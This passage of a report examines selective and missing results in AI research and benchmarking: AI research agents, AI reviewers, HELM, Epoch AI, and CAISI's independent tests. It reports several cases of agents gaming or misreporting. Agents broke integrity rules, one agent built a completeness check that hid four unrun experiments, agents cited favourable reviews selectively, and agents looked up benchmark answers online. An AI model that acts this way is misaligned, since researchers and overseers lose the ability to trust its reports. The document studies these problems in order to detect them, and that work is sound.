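Newer models may report more honestly. The systems that chose by test score in 2025 ran on much older models, as did Trehan and Chopra's. In *Into the Unknown*, 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity check, although GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers passed, as did four of Claude Opus 5.5's, but none of the other six agents' papers did. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of those six, even though it gave up its marketable claims in Kirgis and colleagues' study, so an agent can evidently be willing to report a failure and still be careless about the details.

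The tasks also reward different things. The answer to an open research question can be "no", while an agent that must submit a score for each dataset gains by submitting its highest. Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to check its assistants' work, which probably prevented some errors. They also required a paper and didn't let the agents abstain, so an agent whose ideas had all failed had to report the failure or make something up. Instructions alone don't guarantee honesty, since the agents in *Into the Unknown* knew the rules and mostly broke them.

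The study may also have found no cherry-picking because its sample was small. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and also reported a negative result. But if agents cherry-picked in a third of such projects, all three runs would still be free of it about 30% of the time.

*Into the Unknown* includes a paper in which an AI agent reported its failure honestly but was still faulted for it. GPT-5.6 Sol's new method beat the baseline on one split of the data, but did worse when fitted to all of it and on all three new materials. The agent built the paper around these shortfalls. Lee and colleagues classify this as a failure to go back and find a better method, which is fair if the goal is to solve the problem. Developers who train agents on such verdicts would need to reward the disclosure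 separately, or they might teach the agents to hide the shortfalls.

### What AI summaries add and leave out

Suppose the invented paper from earlier openly reports that its method helps on two of eight benchmarks and hurts on two. A summary that reads "the method improves accuracy" turns a limited finding into a general one and omits both losses.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found language models' summaries of research made broader claims than the original in 26% to 73% of cases. The models were also nearly five times as likely as human writers to broaden a claim. Models have changed considerably since then, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The rates also don't measure how often summaries leave out negative results, because the study looked at how far summaries stretched the findings they included.

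A model that reads only the abstract may strengthen the already strong wording that Thelwall found there, overstating the results further.

For literature reviews, SciConBench tests agents on more than 9,000 scientific questions. The agents search the web with the expert-written answers blocked, and the benchmark compares their conclusions with those answers. The best agent in the original paper scored 0.337 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing statements. That is a poor result, but the score combines all types of error, so it doesn't show whether agents miss negative findings more often than positive ones.

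### Do AI reviewers prefer good news?

The one paper that Trehan and Chopra's system completed reported a negative result, that a plausible way to detect attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards doesn't work well. They submitted it to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 papers. Two AI reviewers and the human reviewer each gave it 4 (borderline accept), and a third AI reviewer gave it 6 (strong accept). The human would have rated it higher if it had also explored alternative methods, and one of the AI reviewers made a similar complaint. So AI reviewers can respond well to a negative result, but a single paper doesn't show how they usually respond, and people had toned down this one's claims before submission.

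In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents could consult their own reviewer and several outside AI reviewing tools. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the problems the human experts later raised, but mixed the serious ones in with minor complaints. Since both papers deserved rejection, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

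One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that review too much weight and cited it in their final reports, even though the other reviews were much harsher. This is a small example of selective reporting by agents that had otherwise reported their experiments honestly.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites audits in which AI reviewers inflated the scores of papers written by language models and marked down critical statements. If that is typical, an agent that revises its paper to get a higher score from an AI reviewer will learn to remove its caveats. Comparing reviews of two versions of the same paper, one where the proposed method wins and one where it loses, would be easier with AI reviewers than with human ones.

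### Do models learn optimism from published papers?

Language models learn about research largely from published papers, which overrepresent successes. Chauhan argues that AI research systems will therefore overestimate how often ideas work, and will spread that bias faster than human scientists could correct it.

Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when someone repeats the study. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present 92% as successful and uses a project in which about 36% of 100 studies held up, which gives a gap of 56 percentage points. An AI system could widen the gap when it searches for papers, when it writes about them and when it evaluates the result. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined 2.18.

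Other researchers have found good evidence for parts of this argument, including that journals publish too few negative results and that summaries broaden claims. But the multipliers are assumptions based loosely on related research, not measurements from a working AI research system. Chauhan points out that even a multiplier of 1.1 at each stage would give a combined 1.33, but this is true only if every stage pushes in the same direction. A sceptical reviewer, like the one that rejected fifteen rounds of drafts, would have a multiplier below 1.

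It is also uncertain whether optimistic agents learned their optimism from papers. Trehan and Chopra suspect it comes instead from the later stage of training, when people reward models for being agreeable and helpful. They also quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found GPT-5 Pro overconfident in existing methods and noted that mathematicians rarely write down why an obvious approach fails. Learning from papers that omit failures and being rewarded for agreeableness would both make a model overconfident, so examples of overconfidence can't show which is the cause.

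Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one on ordinary papers and one on papers plus a large set of recorded failures, and asking both to predict the results of unpublished experiments. In arguing for publishing failures, Lee cites a similar study of failed chemical reactions, but it measured accuracy in chemistry, not whether a model expects too much success.

### Could automatic logs reveal what is missing?

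People often keep poor records of the experiments they run. The software that runs an AI agent can automatically record every experiment, with its settings, random seed and result. A reader with the full record could count the attempts behind a published score, which is impossible with most papers written by people.

*The More You Automate* tested how much logs and code help an AI auditor find problems in papers. The team gave the auditor papers from the two research systems, and half of the papers had a known problem. When the problem was selective choice of results, the auditor caught 32% of cases from the paper alone and 67% when it also had the logs and code. The false alarm rate rose only from 25% to 27%. People would still need to check the auditor's findings, even when it had the logs and code. If one paper in ten had the problem, only about a fifth of the papers it flagged would have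 it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a simpler checker that looks for each reported number in the agent's result files and compares the surrounding words in both places. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 approvals. A checker that only looked for the number would have approved 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. The checker approves only about a quarter of results, and most of those it can't approve are genuine, so its failure to approve a number is not evidence against that number.

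Tracing a paper's numbers to their source checks the results it reports, but finding omissions requires listing every run in the log and checking whether the paper accounts for it. Even that would miss experiments that the agent planned but never ran. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completeness check from the schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Comparing the log with the original plan would have exposed the four missing experiments.

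Few agents or developers keep or release the necessary records. In the same benchmark, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan, logs for each seed or a list of attempted work. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

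An agent that summarises its own session in a log can leave out a failure as easily as it can in a paper. Trehan and Chopra told their agents to add a new entry for each session and never delete or overwrite old ones. This helps, but a record made by the surrounding software would be harder to alter.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) includes notes on a run that show what a good record can preserve. An agent was choosing training examples to make a model better at following instructions. The untrained model scored 47.3%, and one version seemed to reach 52%. When the agent switched to the full set of 541 test prompts, the gain disappeared, and every later attempt at training made the model worse.

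## How can benchmark maintainers and readers recover missing results?

Benchmark maintainers are well placed to recover some missing results by running the tests themselves, and they can set rules that make bad scores harder to hide. Readers can rarely rerun the tests, but they can often work out which results a paper should contain.

### Running every model on every task

When developers submit their own scores to a leaderboard, they can choose which results to leave out. The maintainer can prevent this by running every model on every task.

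*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) filled in missing results for 30 models from 12 organisations. Its 16 core scenarios include answering questions and summarising news, and earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of them, or about three. Some prominent models had no scenario in common, and several had no public results at all. HELM raised the coverage to 96.0%, with the remaining gaps due to technical problems with particular models.

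Filling in a table like this takes a lot of money and computing. HELM required 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models, and about 19,500 GPU hours. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents. They could find no earlier results for many of these model-benchmark pairs, and only two of the benchmarks had been run with the same scaffold on four or more of the models. They also found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. Companies that charge for the extra reasoning have little reason to publicize such a result.

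Testing every model the same way can be unfair to some. Liang and colleagues used the same kind of prompt throughout and warn that a model that does badly under their conditions may do well under others. In their analysis, changing prompt details could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

If the test questions are public, developers can still get around this design by training on them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained "cheating" models on the test sets of ten HELM scenarios to demonstrate this weakness. Developers can also keep a weak model from being tested by not releasing it.

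Cheaper tests make it possible to check models more often. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) started the daily test in *GardenBench* partly because developers can leave failures out of their own reports. It covers 16 models and 11 groups of everyday tasks, such as identifying birds and reading transit maps, and the results go on a public dashboard. A full run costs about $50, but the team still ran the most expensive models less often to save money. They tested three models on only the four text-based groups because those models can't process images.

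In the second half of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% on GardenBench and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, and the lead changed from day to day. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may get better or worse after release. But the benchmark has only about a hundred questions (the paper gives the total as both 102 and 105), so each answer is worth about one percentage point, and randomness in the answers could also explain these changes. The benchmark also marks a correct answer wrong if it includes extra text. Anthropic's models often added extra text, which may have contributed to Claude Fable 5's low score.

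### Keeping every run on the record

A maintainer can refuse to remove public scores, so that developers can't withdraw low ones and readers can count the attempts. The Arena is less strict, since it lets developers withdraw unreleased models before a test ends.

Keeping every run on record preserves faulty runs along with sound ones. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, retracts a run only if the measurement itself failed. Its maintainers noticed two published runs with near-zero scores on one part of the test, one of them below random chance. They retracted both publicly, kept them on record, and tested the models again. When they later improved their software, they reran every model and kept the old results alongside the new ones.

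The rule doesn't cover results that never appear. Someone at Mizan must approve each result before publication, so the maintainers could hold back an awkward one. Developers can also test a model privately on similar questions and submit it only if they expect a good score.

Maintainers lose results by accident too. *SlopBench* (2026), which measures repetitive writing by AI, reports that 232 outputs, or 1.15% of the total, are missing from its own data. The gaps are concentrated in a few places. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, lacks 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs. *SlopBench* recalculates the ranking using only the scenarios that all 18 models completed. The top and bottom stay the same, and seven models in the middle move, each within its published range of ranks.

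### Limiting tries and keeping questions secret

A limit on the number of tries reduces the winner's curse. In the earlier example of equally good variants on a 500-task benchmark, allowing two tries instead of ten cuts the average inflation from 3.0 points to 1.1. The limit also gives developers less feedback for tuning a model to the test. But a developer may waste a try on a software bug, or have too few tries to find a variant that really is better.

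Developers can evade a limit on submissions by using several names. If the questions are public, they can also run the test themselves as often as they like, so a limit works best when the questions are secret.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, shows what hidden test cases can reveal. It scored 14 models both on test cases it gave them and on hidden ones. Thirteen models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the provided cases, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher. Argon ranked fifth on the provided cases and eighth on the hidden ones, but the two rankings were otherwise very similar (correlation 0.96). Argon's larger gap is not evidence of cheating, because a solution tuned to visible cases will often do worse on others.

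Keeping benchmark questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones, which are common even in well-known benchmarks. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoids this for models with downloadable weights by running them on cloud servers it controls. It has to test closed models through their developers' services or another cloud service.

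*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them and publish the results but not the questions. It cites the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP as a precedent. Manufacturers have voluntarily taken part in its independent crash tests since 1997.

### Publishing the answers to each question

Item-level results list each question with the model's answer and score. They let a reader compare two models question by question, check whether the developer excluded any questions, and calculate a different average.

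Published prompts and answers also expose errors that an average would hide. HELM published all of its own, so Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, could rerun three models on 14 of its benchmarks and compare the scores item by item. On one reasoning test, the official answers from Pythia, an open model, were blank and had scored zero, which someone who saw only the average would have blamed on the model. In the rerun, Pythia gave real answers and scored low, but above zero.

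Logs of an agent's actions can also reveal problems with its results. When Kapoor and colleagues used AI to search their logs, they found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. They also found that test data had leaked into one of the scaffolds, and they dropped that scaffold's results.

The main drawback of publishing item-level results is that the questions and answers can end up in the training data of future models. Epoch AI puts most of its logs behind a test that blocks automated visitors. For FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, it shows models' answers to only ten public questions. A developer can also meet a demand for item-level results by publishing only the files from its best run. Released code isn't always a reliable guide to how an evaluation was run. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity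 benchmarks, had to record separately what each paper described and what its code did, because the two could be inconsistent.

### Where can a reader look up results?

For years, many researchers looked up results on Papers with Code, which linked papers to their code and ranked methods on each benchmark. Meta closed the site in July 2025. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, the losses included old benchmark tables, rankings, and links between papers and independent versions of their code, and some of this information can't be fully recovered. Hugging Face said it would continue the work, but it requires models to be publicly available on its own site, whereas Papers with Code accepted results from anywhere.

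*Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a new site at a similar address. A week after its launch in May 2026, the site had about 3,000 results. Niels, who works at Hugging Face, uses AI agents to extract results from papers. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, Niels said that the agents had so far read only influential papers already known to have state-of-the-art results. That is a sensible way to start a leaderboard, but a database built from such papers will contain few negative results.

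Epoch AI has run a public benchmarking hub since November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, its capabilities index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of these benchmarks itself and takes the other scores from outside leaderboards. It tests most models several times on its own benchmarks, including 16 times on the science test GPQA Diamond.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has a shared store of results called *Every Eval Ever*. By May 2026, it had more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors can't alter an accepted record, and errors require a visible correction or retraction. If two sources disagree, the store keeps both scores, as it does for Llama-65B on MMLU.

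Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records in their store to include more results, but this makes many scores hard to compare. Averaged over the store's 31 formats, only 23% of records give the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The store also runs no tests, so it can't recover a result that nobody has published.

Few scores have an independent check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results, many of them from the same store. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party reported a score. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

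### When an independent score differs from the developer's

An independent tester can reach a different conclusion from the developer even if every published score is correct. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it appeared to match in DeepSeek's results.

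| CAISI's benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
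| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the difference. The three largest gaps are on benchmarks that don't appear in DeepSeek's report. One of them, PortBench, is private to CAISI, so DeepSeek can't have hidden a score on it. CAISI's results don't show whether DeepSeek ran the other two.

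CAISI was selective in its presentation too. Its chart of the benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report shows only those on which DeepSeek's model trailed American models, although the full table includes four benchmarks on which it scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supplied some results that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had not reported. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had published no results on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an agent's emails or documents. On one test of safeguards, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop software attacks. But some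 of the missing results were favorable to Z.ai. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged it probably more resistant than other open models.

Differences in settings can also produce a gap without anyone hiding a result. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Some companies that host open models cut answers short or return errors, which a tester may count as failures. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing time and memory limits raised agents' scores by roughly 5–10%.

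When a rerun produces a different score from the published one, it can be impossible to identify which setting caused the gap. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond in October 2024, but it averaged 55% in 16 runs by Epoch AI. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, and notes that testers often don't publish the prompt and temperature they used.

Gaps of this size seem to be unusual on that benchmark. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published scores for eight leading models, each from a different developer, and found no significant differences. The seven scores published by the developers themselves were about one point higher on average than Epoch AI's, which could easily be chance.

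*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found similar agreement on agent benchmarks. Using the same set-up throughout, it matched or exceeded the published score for 61 of 66 model-benchmark pairs. Four of the five exceptions were on SWE-bench Pro, where the public test environments include later code changes that can reveal the solution. These comparisons suggest that leading developers' published scores are usually reproducible, but they can't show which scores the developers left out.

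### How to read a results table

A reader can look for missing or misleading results in five steps:

1. List the benchmarks that earlier papers on the same problem used, and note which ones are absent.
2. Compare the abstract with every table, including those in the appendix.
3. Check whether the authors tuned the baseline as carefully as their own method.
4. Look for error bars, the number of random seeds, and the number of variants the authors tried.
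5. Search for independent reruns.

For the third step, the reader can look up the baseline's scores in other papers. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) automates this for methods that learn from networks, such as papers linked by citations. In 67.1% of the 885 papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a score another paper had already published for the same method. The resulting website also adds simple baselines that a paper left out.

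The 67.1% figure probably overestimates the share of papers with weak baselines. Ritzert counted any difference as significant when neither paper gave an error range, and some of the scores may come from slightly different tests. The best of many published scores also tends to be high partly by luck. Weak baselines were less common on a group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard, perhaps because authors can easily look up the best scores.

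Readers can also check who ran the baseline. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on language models with downloadable weights. The developers had rerun all the rival models under one set-up for only eight of the reports, while for 22 they had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation.

If a paper gives no error bars, the reader can estimate the noise from the number of test questions, using the formula at the start of this report. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions where both methods score around 50%, a lead needs to be about 4.5 points to be significant.

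### Trying the procedure on the invented paper

Suppose the invented paper includes only the results on benchmarks 1 to 4 and omits the rest, including the losses on benchmarks 7 and 8. The abstract reports a gain of "up to 4.0 points". The reader finds three earlier papers on the same problem. All three used benchmark 7, two used benchmarks 5 and 6, and none used benchmark 8.

| Step | What the reader finds | What the reader still can't tell |
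|---|---|---|
| Earlier benchmarks | Benchmarks 5, 6 and 7 are missing | Whether the authors ran them, and that benchmark 8 exists |
| Abstract and tables | The 4.0-point gain is on one benchmark, the average is 1.4 points, and two results are neutral | How the method did on benchmarks outside the paper |
| Baseline | Its scores match those in earlier papers | How many settings the authors tried for their own method |
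| Error bars, seeds and variants | The paper doesn't mention them | Whether each score is from a single run or the best of ten |
| Independent reruns | There are none, because the paper is new | Whether the gain would hold up |

The procedure shows that the abstract exaggerates and that the paper omits a standard benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the authors hid anything. If they released their code, the reader could run it on benchmark 7 and would probably find the loss. Otherwise, the reader could ask the authors whether they had tried that benchmark.

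If the results for benchmarks 5 to 8 had been in an appendix, a reader following the second step would have found both losses within minutes. Without those results, the reader has no reason to suspect the largest loss in the set, 2.4 points on benchmark 8. An independent service could find it by running the method on all eight benchmarks. But HELM, Epoch AI and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard mostly test well-known models and are unlikely to test a new method from an ordinary paper.
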